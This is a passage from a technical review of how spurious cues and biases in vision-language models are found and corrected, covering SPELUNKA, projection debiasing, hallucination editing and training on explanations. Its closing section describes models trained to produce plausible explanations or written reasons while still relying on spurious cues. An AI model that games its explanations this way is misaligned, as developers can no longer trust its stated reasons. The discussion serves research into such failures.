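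2. A language model, Llama 3.1, extracts objects and descriptions from the captions, such as "window" or "plaid shirt". The researchers call these entities.
3. A clustering step merges entities with the same meaning, such as "TV" and "television". Entities that appear fewer than ten times drop out.
4. The model under examination ranks all the images by how well they match a query, such as "person".
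5. SPELUNKA compares how often each entity appears in the top *k* images and in the whole collection.

If smiling people make up a larger share of the top results for "person" than of the whole collection, the model favours images of smiling people. To filter out chance differences, SPELUNKA resamples the data 1,000 times and keeps only entities whose 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. The researchers also usually require a difference of at least 5 percentage points.

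The captions will contain mistakes, and the captioning model may have biases of its own. Parent and colleagues prove that this need not reverse the result. Let *p* be the true share of images that contain an entity, α the chance that a caption mentions the entity when it is there, and β the chance that a caption mentions it when it isn't. The share of captions that mention it is then, on average,

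$$\hat p=\alpha p+\beta(1-p)=\beta+(\alpha-\beta)\,p$$

Subtracting the value for the whole collection from the value for the top results removes the first β:

$$\hat p_{\text{top}}-\hat p_{\text{all}}=(\alpha-\beta)\,(p_{\text{top}}-p_{\text{all}})$$

If the captioner mentions the entity more often when it is present than when it is absent, α − β is positive, so the observed difference has the same sign as the true one. The observed difference is no larger in magnitude than the true one, because α − β is at most 1.

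Suppose a collection contains 2,000 photographs of waterbirds and the query is "a duck". The captioner mentions a buoy in 60% of the photographs that contain one (α = 0.60) and in 5% of those that don't (β = 0.05).

| | Photographs with a buoy | Captions that mention a buoy |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 photographs | 10% | 0.05 + 0.55 × 0.10 = 10.5% |
| Top 100 for "a duck" | 30% | 0.05 + 0.55 × 0.30 = 21.5% |
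| Difference | 20 points | 11 points |

The captions understate the bias by almost half but show its direction correctly.

The proof assumes that the captioner has the same error rates in both sets, but the top results are not a random sample. They may be clearer photographs, or photographs that are easy for the captioner for the same reasons as for the model under examination. Suppose buoys are in 30% of the photographs in both sets, so there is no bias, but the captioner detects 90% of them in the top results and 60% overall. Buoys then appear in the captions of 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.30 = 30.5% of the top results and 21.5% of the collection. SPELUNKA would report a 9-point bias that doesn't exist. If buoys were in only 25% of the top results, it would report a bias in the wrong direction. Researchers could check for this by labelling a sample from each set by hand.

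The derivation also concerns averages, and a small set of top results can differ from the average by chance. Parent and colleagues prove that, with probability of at least 1 − δ, the observed difference lies within this distance of its expected value:

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\tfrac12\Big(\tfrac1k+\tfrac1n\Big)\ln\frac{4}{\delta}}$$

With the top 100 results from 2,000 images and a certainty of 95%, ε is about 15 points, so the theorem can't guarantee the direction of the 11-point difference in the example. Such bounds are conservative, and in practice SPELUNKA relies on resampling, but most of the differences it reports are smaller than 15 points.

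### What SPELUNKA found

The query "person" gave the clearest results for the model AIMv2 on FairFace, a collection of face photographs. Asian women were over-represented in the top results by 18.7 points, Asian men by 16.9 points and smiling people by 12.3 points. To check whether such biases came from the models rather than from one collection, Parent and colleagues repeated the query on another face collection, UTKFace. Of the 15 combinations of entity and model that were significant on FairFace and could be compared, 14 were biased in the same direction on UTKFace. The exception was smiling in one version of CLIP, which went from −8.7 points on FairFace to +2.0 on UTKFace.

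Chance alone would rarely produce 14 agreements out of 15, but the 15 results are not independent, since seven come from AIMv2. Some agreements are also slight. For example, shirts were over-represented by 6.1 points on FairFace but by only 0.4 on UTKFace. And if the same captioner described both collections, a mistake it made in both would count as agreement. Captions from two other models, LLaVA and Qwen3-VL, gave broadly similar results in a separate check, which makes this less of a worry.

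Parent and colleagues ran a test closer to the one by Adebayo and colleagues by planting a bias. They turned half of a set of photographs of televisions grey and used CLIP to search the set for "expensive". None of the top 20 results was grey, and SPELUNKA listed "black-and-white" as the strongest bias without any hint. This bias was easy to find because a caption can name a property of the whole image, which has no location for a heatmap to highlight. One of BLIP's captions for FairFace mentions a "blurry background", the kind of signal that the heatmaps missed, but nobody has tested SPELUNKA on a planted blur.

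Parent and colleagues also compared SPELUNKA with earlier methods. No existing method performed the same task, so they adapted methods for finding groups of images on which a classifier makes mistakes. Their version of Domino groups images by their vectors and uses the average vector of each group as a feature. Their version of RaVL first cuts the images into quadrants, so a feature can represent part of an image. For SPELUNKA, the features were the similarities between an image and the most over- or under-represented entities.

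A classifier then used the features to predict which images CLIP would rank in its top 5% for a query. The score, AUROC, is the probability that the classifier rates a random top-5% image above a random image from the rest, so 0.5 is chance. These are the scores with 16 features.

| Collection and query | SPELUNKA | Domino | RaVL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion products, jewelry | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
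| Emotional scenes, person | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Faces, face | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Household photographs, TV | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Household photographs, home | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Household photographs, street view | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Average | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

With fewer features the lead was less consistent. For jewelry, SPELUNKA scored 0.56 with two entities, below Domino's 0.61.

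A high score shows that the entities predict the ranking, but it doesn't show that they are spurious. Entities that define the query would also predict the ranking well. Parent and colleagues leave it to people to decide which associations are harmful. Part of the score may also come from the geometry of CLIP. The text vectors of different words overlap, so an image's similarities to almost any 16 words reveal something about its similarity to "jewelry". A baseline of 16 random words would show how much the choice of entities matters, but Parent and colleagues didn't include one.

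### Testing with altered images

Someone who already has a hypothesis can test it without captions or heatmaps. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, suspected that generative models answer questions about familiar things from memory. They made images in which a familiar thing had changed, such as a bird with three legs, a puma with five, or an Adidas shoe with four stripes. An image generator added the legs, and people removed pictures in which the change was unclear. They asked the models neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

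In 2025, five leading models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. On the altered images, their accuracy averaged 17.05% across seven kinds of task, and was only 2.12% for counting animal legs. Poor counting alone can't explain this, because 75.7% of all answers were the familiar number or, in puzzles with a repeating pattern, the number the pattern suggested. Newer models may do better.

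When Vo and colleagues removed the background in a further test, accuracy rose to 38.1% and the share of familiar answers fell to 35.1%. An isolated object may be easier to count, but the sharp fall in familiar answers suggests that the background also prompted the models to answer from memory.

Researchers can test a single hypothesis about bias on many images. In *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026) hypothesised that the colour of printed words affects how models interpret them. They rendered sentences such as "The new system is excellent but has terrible design" as images, and recoloured either the positive or the negative words in six colours at three strengths. Models classified each sentence as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (1). With Qwen2-VL-7B, the average score rose by up to 0.42 when positive words were green or blue and fell by up to 0.48 when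 negative words were red. The average scores for two versions of LLaVA never moved by more than 0.06. These experiments measure the size of a bias directly, which heatmaps do not, but they can't reveal biases unrelated to colour.

### How common shortcuts are and whether larger models avoid them

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public contrastive models for two known kinds of shortcut. One test used CelebA, where gender is the misleading cue to blond hair. The other used UrbanCars, where the task is to tell city cars from country cars despite two misleading cues, the background and an object beside the car. A country car, such as an off-road vehicle, might stand on a city street next to a traffic light.

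For each collection, they grouped the images by combination of correct answer and cues, with four groups for CelebA and eight for UrbanCars. They then reported each model's accuracy in its worst group. If a model's average accuracy is high but its accuracy in the worst group is low, it may be relying on a cue that fails in that group.

Shortcuts appear to be widespread. Across families with at least three models, average accuracy on the worst group was between 55% and 87% on CelebA and between 51% and 80% on UrbanCars, where guessing would give 50%. The cues may not cause all of these errors, since a model that calls too many cars "urban" would also do badly on its worst group, whatever the background. The study does not estimate how many models are biased, and its two tests cover only cues that researchers already knew about.

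Larger models recognised objects better but didn't reliably resist the cues. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the models have the same order by size and by accuracy.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models often have better training data too, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. In 26 such comparisons, the larger model scored on average 2.6 points higher on ImageNet, but 0.6 points lower on CelebA and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars. The UrbanCars results varied widely, with 12 gains and 13 losses. The comparisons therefore suggest that size doesn't remove these shortcuts, but they are weaker evidence that it makes them worse.

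The choice of model matters a great deal, and general accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model does in its worst group. Two models with ImageNet accuracies of 83.1% and 83.0% scored 86.4% and 31.2% in their worst UrbanCars groups. A score far below 50% means the model's answers in that group are systematically wrong. Models trained on one carefully filtered dataset averaged 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size, although the models also differed in design. The study tested 194 models, none with more than 3.6 billion parameters, and only on matching images to short captions, so the results may not hold for large generative models.

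### Where language bias arises

The words a generative model receives can also mislead it. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, using sentences with one word missing. In one photograph, women are playing soccer on a beach while men play volleyball. Given "Some women are playing __ on the beach", a model may write "volleyball", the word it would predict without the picture.

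To find where the mistake arises, Fang and colleagues asked separate questions about each picture. For the beach photograph, they asked whether soccer was being played, whether the women were playing soccer and the men volleyball, and whether the women were playing volleyball or the men soccer. They then compared sentences where the model kept a wrong text-based guess with sentences where it used the image to correct that guess.

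When four small open models kept their wrong guess, they were somewhat worse at recognising the relevant object or activity (by 9.8 points) and at matching it to the right people (by 10.7 points). They were much worse, by 33.7 points, at rejecting the false combinations, so they often recognised the soccer game but failed to rule out volleyball. Gemma 3 4B, for instance, rejected the false combinations in 16.1% of the cases with a language bias and 59.8% of the others.

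A weakness of the questions is that the right answer was always "yes" for recognising and matching and always "no" for rejecting, so a model that tends to agree with any question would fail only at rejecting. This could explain why all the rejection scores were low, but it explains less well why they were so much lower in the biased cases.

Sometimes a model answered all these questions correctly and still filled in the wrong word. This happened more often when the text alone strongly favoured the wrong word. Accuracy dropped by between 1.8 and 7.8 points in five models, and some groups had only about 50 cases. Fang and colleagues also reworded sentences to weaken the expectation of the wrong word without changing what the sentences described. Replacing "holding up to her" with "holding in front of her" could change the model's answer. They selected these examples to show that the effect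 exists, not to measure how common it is, and they don't claim that expectations from text are the only cause.

Vo and colleagues found a similar gap by looking inside models. They trained a simple classifier to predict the number of legs from the image encoder's vectors, and it was correct 95.26% of the time. The vectors therefore contained information about the extra leg, or at least some trace of the editing that added it, and the error probably arose later, when the language model used the image.

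### What explanations add to black-box testing

Black-box testing, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs, can reveal a lot about its biases. SPELUNKA discovered the planted bias against grey images from the model's ranking alone. Testing with altered images measures how much a cue changes the answer, and it works with commercial models whose internal vectors are secret. Heatmaps need to be followed by such a test anyway. BiLRP highlighted both logos and faces in CLIP, and only the follow-up experiments showed that the logos did clear damage while the faces did little. The need for a hypothesis is also becoming less of an obstacle. In the study by Vo and colleagues, one model listed 100 animals and another added the legs, and the same approach could test thousands of possible cues.

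But a black-box test can separate two cues only if some images contain one without the other. If every X-ray with printed text also shows COVID-19, a model that relies on the text will pass every test on that collection, including comparisons between groups of images. BiLRP can still highlight the text. SPELUNKA can list only what its captioner mentions, and a caption of an X-ray is unlikely to mention a faint mark left by one hospital's scanner. A heatmap could highlight the mark because it doesn't depend on captions, though somebody would have to notice the mark and understand what it was.

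Looking inside the model also helps to locate a fault. Wrong answers about five-legged animals do not by themselves show whether the image encoder failed to detect the extra leg or the language model failed to use that information. A developer needs to know which happened to repair the model, because more training for the encoder would not help if it already detects the leg.

No study has compared explanations with image editing on the same unknown bias. The closest is the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, in which people who weren't warned about the shortcut trusted the model slightly less when they saw explanations, but still didn't reject it. The comparison group saw only predictions and couldn't edit the images. A fairer test would be to plant a shortcut, give one team explanations and another image-editing tools, and record which team could name the shortcut first.

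## Using explanations to improve a model

If an explanation correctly identifies the part of a model that responds to the buoy, a developer can try switching that part off. Researchers make similar edits to generative models to stop them from mentioning objects that aren't in the picture. They also train models on explanations, either by rewarding a model for relying on the regions people consider relevant or by teaching it the reasons experts give. Each approach has produced more accurate models, but accuracy can also rise for reasons unrelated to the explanations.

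### Removing heads that respond to the background

Gandelsman and colleagues used their labels for CLIP's attention heads to make the model less dependent on backgrounds. They removed the heads whose descriptions were about places, again by averaging out their contributions, and tested the model on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto pictures of land or water. The table shows accuracy in percent for two sizes of CLIP.

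| | Large model, before | Large model, after | Largest model, before | Largest model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water bird on water | 93.1 | 92.1 | 69.8 | 62.3 |
| Water bird on land | 66.2 | 77.8 | 37.2 | 43.3 |
| Land bird on water | 47.7 | 72.9 | 71.0 | 87.9 |
| Land bird on land | 94.8 | 94.9 | 96.4 | 98.0 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73.1% to 84.2% in one model and from 77.0% to 84.1% in the other. Accuracy fell on images of water birds on water, probably because the water had helped the model classify them correctly.

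Removing ten random heads also helped the large model, raising its worst-group accuracy from 47.7% to 57.7% in the best of five attempts. Up to 10 points of the 25-point gain might therefore have come from removing heads of any kind. In the largest model, random removal made no difference, but removing the place heads raised worst-group accuracy by only 6.1 points.

Labelling heads by hand is slow, and people can disagree about what a list of descriptions has in common. In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) instead find the heads by taking images in which the bird and the background conflict, and comparing which heads most influence the model when it is wrong and when it is right. Heads that stand out in wrong answers probably favour the class that usually goes with the background, while those that stand out in right answers probably respond to the bird.

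Yeo and colleagues average out the background heads, then strengthen the bird heads. GPT-4o lists visual differences between water birds and land birds, and CLIP's text encoder turns each difference into a direction *u* of length 1. The output *z* of a bird head becomes

$$z'=z+(z\cdot u)\,u$$

which doubles the part of the output that lies along *u*. With the large model, accuracy in the worst group rose from 44.5% to 51.8% when they only removed heads, to 72.9% when they only strengthened heads, and to 74.6% when they did both. Most of the improvement therefore came from adding weight to the evidence about the bird.

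Removing background heads can also do harm. When Yeo and colleagues removed the heads identified with TextSpan, accuracy on CounterAnimal's photographs of animals in unusual habitats, such as polar bears on grass, fell by between 1.3 and 3.6 points in all three sizes of CLIP. Their own method raised accuracy on these photographs, but by at most 1.1 points. They also found that most of the TextSpan heads contain knowledge of the background itself, so a model without them is worse at recognising places. On Waterbirds, their own method mainly found heads that link a background to a type of bird, and removing those harmed background recognition much less.

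### Projecting a concept out of a vector

Developers can also leave the heads alone and remove a concept from the finished vector. If *w* is a vector of length 1 that points in the direction of the concept, the edited version of a vector *v* is

$$v'=v-(v\cdot w)\,w$$

This is called projection. The edited vector stands at right angles to *w* and keeps everything else.

Suppose vectors have only two numbers. The first is positive for water in the background and negative for land. The second is positive for the features of a water bird and negative for those of a land bird. The text "a water bird" has the vector (0.8, 0.6) and "a land bird" has (−0.8, −0.6), because water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land. A photograph of a sparrow over a lake has the vector (0.8, −0.6). Its score for "a water bird" is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.28 and its score for "a land bird"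 is −0.28, so the model wrongly labels it a water bird. Removing the direction *w* = (1, 0) changes the photograph's vector to (0, −0.6). The scores become −0.36 and 0.36, so the model correctly labels it a land bird.

In practice, nobody knows the exact direction of "water". Researchers often estimate it using the vector of a text about water, which may also point slightly towards water birds. Suppose the estimate is (0.96, 0.28). The model still classifies the sparrow correctly, but a duck on water, with the vector (0.8, 0.6), scores only 0.12 for "a water bird" instead of the 0.36 it would score with the exact direction. Projecting out the estimated direction removes two thirds of the evidence about the bird that the exact direction would have kept.

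Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, ran into this problem when they removed directions from CLIP's text vectors. Plain projection raised accuracy in the worst group on Waterbirds from 39.6% to 48.1% for one version of CLIP, but for another version it lowered accuracy on CelebA from 72.8% to 71.1%. To correct the directions, they added pairs of texts such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor", whose vectors should be the same once gender is gone. With *P*<sub>0</sub> for the plain projection and *S* for the set of pairs, they solve

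$$\min_P\ \lVert P-P_0\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\lVert Pz_i-Pz_j\rVert^2$$

The first term keeps the edit close to the plain projection, and the second makes the paired vectors *z<sub>i</sub>* and *z<sub>j</sub>* more alike. The two accuracies rose to 74.0% and 76.1%. But when Yeo and colleagues applied this method to their largest model, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 50.3% to 18.1%.

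Removing one direction may also be too little to eliminate a bias. *IndicFairFace* (2026), which studies geographical bias in images of Indian faces, trains a classifier to detect the bias and removes the direction the classifier uses. It repeats this with new classifiers until they do no better than chance. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) warns that stopping early can leave some of the bias in place, while removing more directions can damage the task information in the vectors. It therefore adds back a neutral average along the removed directions. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) argues that developers don't need to train an extra network for such edits, because a formula can find the best compromises between fairness and accuracy.

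Projection can correct a newly discovered bias. When Parent and colleagues used AIMv2 to search a collection of faces for "good", the results included too many smiling people. Projection brought their share back in line with the whole collection. This shows that the edit corrected the bias it targeted, but not whether it made other searches worse.

### Biases that return through another cue

Projection can make a model worse if the images contain several misleading cues. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, tested this on UrbanCars, where both the background and an object beside the car are misleading. A simple classifier trained on CLIP's unedited vectors was 38.7% accurate on its worst group. Three methods used a language model to identify cues that might mislead the classifier, then removed them. Worst-group accuracy fell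 to between 3.2% and 11.3%, and overall accuracy also fell for the two methods for which it was reported.

The problem was partly that the language model could not guess which objects the makers of UrbanCars had placed beside the vehicles, though it could guess that certain vehicles usually appear against certain backgrounds. When Mertia and colleagues gave two of the methods the correct cues, accuracy in the worst group improved to 17.7% and 21.0%, still far below the result without any edit.

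They suggest that the directions for the two cues overlap too much. The cosine between them is 0.58, so removing one direction leaves the other with 81% of its length (√(1 − 0.58²)). The classifier can then rely more heavily on what remains. Removing several directions partly prevents this, but may also remove information about the car.

Mertia and colleagues' own method works without anyone naming the cues. It finds pairs of images from different classes that CLIP places very close together. Among the 986 closest pairs, 94.8% shared at least one misleading cue, compared with 18.1% of all pairs. The method then learns a transformation that moves such pairs apart. This raised accuracy in the worst-performing group to 81.2%, while the best competing method reached 61.3%. A developer can thus repair a model without an explanation of what was wrong, although an explanation would still help in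 checking the repair.

### Editing out hallucinated objects

A similar projection can keep a generative model from mentioning an object that isn't in the image. In *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024) first use the logit lens to estimate the probability of a word such as "fork" at every image position and layer. They take the highest of these probabilities as the model's internal confidence in the object, which tends to be lower when the object is absent.

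If the confidence is below a threshold, their method, ProjectAway, edits the vectors at the image positions. With *k* for one of these vectors and *t* for the text vector of the object,

$$k'=k-\alpha\,\frac{k\cdot t}{\lVert t\rVert^2}\,t\qquad\text{if } k\cdot t>0$$

With α = 1, this is ordinary projection, which reduces the part of *k* along *t* to zero. For LLaVA-1.5, the researchers chose α = 3.5, which reverses the sign of that part. If it was 0.2, it becomes 0.2 − 3.5 × 0.2 = −0.5, so the edited vector points away from "fork".

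On 500 photographs, the number of hallucinated objects in LLaVA's captions fell 24%, from 583 to 444. In another model, InstructBLIP, it fell 26%, from 564 to 419. At much higher values of α, the captions became nonsensical and stopped mentioning the real objects too.

The main text has no comparison with random directions, but another experiment partly makes up for this. When Jiang and colleagues removed objects known to be hallucinated, the share of LLaVA's captions with at least one hallucination fell from 51.1% to 35.5%. When they used the same settings to remove real objects, the share rose slightly, to 52.4%. Therefore, not every edit of this size reduces hallucinations.

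Real objects were also harder to remove. When the researchers targeted objects one at a time, only 7% of real objects disappeared from LLaVA's captions, compared with 86% of hallucinated ones. This matters because the confidence threshold misclassifies some real objects as hallucinations. However, these will mostly be objects that the model detects with low confidence, such as a knife half hidden under a napkin, and they may be easier to delete than the average real object. A blind user who relies on the caption would not know that anything was missing.

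Several methods from 2026 try to make the edits more precise. *Beyond Global Editing* (2026) adapts the edit to each image instead of applying one fixed edit to every input. It bases the edit on the results of running the model on the original image and on a masked version designed to cause hallucinations. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) subtracts the main directions of a text-based space from the image vectors, on the theory that these directions contain expectations from language rather than information from the image. *Hallucination-aware intermediate representation edit in large vision-language models* (2026) edits the text vectors and makes a separate editing decision for each token. Combining it with ProjectAway reduced hallucinations further, and used alone it preserved LLaVA-1.5's performance on two broad tests.

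*Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) reports that adding or subtracting such directions also changes how the model writes, because the directions mix hallucination with other properties of the text. This could make an edit look better than it is. A model that becomes more cautious and names fewer objects will invent fewer, even if it recognises the image no better. Jiang and colleagues checked for this when they removed known hallucinations, and found that the number of correctly named objects rose slightly.

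### Rewarding a model for using the right regions

Instead of editing a finished model, developers can include explanations in its training. Ramprasaath Selvaraju and colleagues, who had introduced Grad-CAM, proposed a method called HINT in 2019. It uses maps of the regions that people looked at to answer questions about images. If *v<sub>i</sub>* is the vector of region *i*, the model's sensitivity to that region is the sum of the gradients of the answer's probability:

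$$S_i=\sum_c\frac{\partial\,p(a\mid I,Q)}{\partial v_{i,c}}$$

HINT penalises the model whenever it is more sensitive to one of two regions but people paid more attention to the other. For example, if people looked more at the duck than at the buoy but the model is more sensitive to the buoy, training pushes the two sensitivities towards the human order. A related method, SCR, penalises the model if an unimportant region affects the right answer more than an important one does.

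HINT and SCR both improved accuracy by 8 to 10 points on VQA-CP, a visual question answering test in which the usual answers to each type of question differ between the training and test data. A model that has memorised the usual answers does badly on this test, so the gains seemed to show that the models had learned to use the relevant parts of the image.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested that conclusion by training the same model with the wrong regions. In one version, they reversed the human scores so that the least relevant regions counted as the most important. In others, they assigned the scores at random.

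| Regions the model had to rely on | HINT, test accuracy | SCR, test accuracy | HINT, training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 40.1% | 40.1% | 84.0% |
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% | 73.9% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% | 71.2% |
| Random but fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% | 72.0% |
| Random and changing during training | 48.1% | 49.2% | 71.9% |

The choice of regions made no significant difference to test accuracy. On about 90% of questions, the versions of HINT trained on relevant and on wrong regions were either both correct or both incorrect.

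All the versions got worse on the training data (last column), so they had probably forgotten some of the usual answers. This would explain why their test scores improved, since those answers are misleading on the test. Shrestha and colleagues confirmed that such forgetting could be enough to raise test accuracy. They used a much simpler penalty that pushed the scores of all answers, including right ones, towards zero. Applying it to 1% of the training data raised test accuracy to 48.9%. On VQAv2, an ordinary test where the usual answers are the same as in training, HINT lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

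Training on relevant regions improved the explanations somewhat. It increased the number of right answers for which the region the model was most sensitive to was among the three most relevant, but this was still true of only 30% of right answers with HINT and 20% with SCR. Accuracy also rose, but it rose just as much without better explanations.

*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) replies that these methods had little chance to work with the data used. Many questions concern objects that the model's image features don't contain, so it can't learn to rely on them. The labels for relevant regions are also unreliable. In the GQA dataset, matching objects by position marks 5.4 objects per question as relevant, but only 2.6 are relevant by meaning. With cleaner data, relevant regions might help more than random ones. But the original conclusion still doesn't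 hold, because bad labels can't explain why random regions helped so much.

### Better answers with worse evidence

Ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) rewards a model for right answers, whatever they are based on. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured how this affects the evidence behind the answers. They computed heatmaps with Chefer's method and counted the evidence as valid if at least half of a map's total brightness fell on the object. Across four models and four image collections, full fine-tuning raised average accuracy from 53.7% to 81.6% but lowered the share of right answers with valid evidence from 71.3% to 67.0%.

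Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes right answers less trustworthy. But the share of right answers backed by valid evidence can fall even if the model gives more such answers than before. The table breaks down results calculated from the reported percentages for one version of CLIP on ImageNet.

| Share of all images | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, valid evidence | 55% | 67% |
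| Right answer, invalid evidence | 8% | 14% |
| Wrong answer | 37% | 19% |

Right answers became more common, both with and without valid evidence, but the heatmaps became a weaker sign of whether an answer was right. Before fine-tuning, the model was right on 66% of images with valid evidence and 48% of the others. Afterwards, the figures were 83% and 72%. Like other comparisons with object outlines, the measure assesses the heatmaps' plausibility, not their faithfulness.

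Adding a penalty for invalid evidence, as HINT does, might reverse the decline. But the decline shows that a model's accuracy can improve a great deal even when its explanations do not, so a rise in accuracy is not evidence that the model has learned better reasons.

### Training on written reasons

A written reason can teach a model more than a label can. The label "pneumonia" gives only the diagnosis, while a radiologist's sentence may also name the supporting sign and its location in the lung. Kayser describes language as a constraint that helps a model represent medical images as people interpret them. His brain MRI models, trained from scratch with radiologists' reports, did better on several later tasks. The reports provided training signals in a field with few labelled images.

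The gains in his chest X-ray models are harder to interpret because they depended on larger models and chain-of-thought prompting, either of which could raise accuracy even if the reasons were poor. Larger models are often more accurate, and writing out intermediate steps gives a model more computation before it answers.

An experiment like the one by Shrestha and colleagues could separate these effects by training one model on the real reasons and another on reasons swapped between patients with the same diagnosis. The swapped reasons would have the same length, vocabulary and link to the diagnosis, but would describe the wrong X-ray. If both models improved equally, the descriptions of individual images would not be the cause of the improvement.

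### Comparing with the wrong explanation

The same principle applies to edits. A developer who removes a head because of its label should also test removing other heads instead, and one who projects out a concept should test other directions of the same strength. Only improvement beyond what these comparison edits produce can count as evidence for the explanation. Shrestha and colleagues also recommend reporting accuracy on the training data, because a model that has learned to use the right regions should not get much worse there.

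Among the recent studies, Yeo and colleagues follow this principle most closely. They applied their full method, which combines removal and strengthening, to randomly chosen heads. This lowered the large model's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 44.5% to 15.2%, so choosing the right heads was essential.

Their test of gender bias is less clear. They measured how much more accurately CLIP recognises a person's occupation for one gender than for the other. For the ten occupations with the largest gaps, the average gap in the largest model fell from 67.7 to 27.4 points with the chosen heads, but also fell to 33.4 with random heads. Since the researchers had selected these occupations for their large gaps, almost any disturbance of the model might have reduced them. Across all occupations, the chosen heads reduced the average gap from 15.2 to 10.1 points, while random heads left it almost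 unchanged at 15.0. The explanation therefore accounts for some of the improvement, but much less than the figures for the ten worst occupations suggest.

### Training a model to look right

Training on explanations carries a further risk, because a model can learn to produce better explanations without changing what it relies on. HINT, for example, rewards a model for having the right gradients, but gradients measure only the effect of small changes. Suppose a model detects a buoy with strength *b* = 0.9 and a duck's features with strength *d* = 0.8, and computes its score for "duck" as

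$$s=\min(1,\,2b)+0.1\,d=1+0.08=1.08$$

Making the buoy slightly weaker or stronger doesn't change the score, because 2*b is well above 1. The gradient is therefore 0 for the buoy and 0.1 for the duck, and people would also rank the duck above the buoy. But removing the buoy lowers the score to 0.08, while removing the duck lowers it only to 1.00. The model's ranking is perfect by HINT's standard, even though its score depends almost entirely on the buoy.

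Training a model on written reasons carries the same risk, since it can learn to imitate radiologists' reasons and still base its diagnosis on a hospital's label printed on the image. Training with rewards carries this risk too. The rewards in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* taught models to include visual information whether or not it was correct.

After training a model to improve its explanations, developers can no longer treat a good explanation as independent evidence that the model is sound. They would have to check the model with a test not used in training, such as painting a buoy out of a bird photo and asking again which bird it shows.
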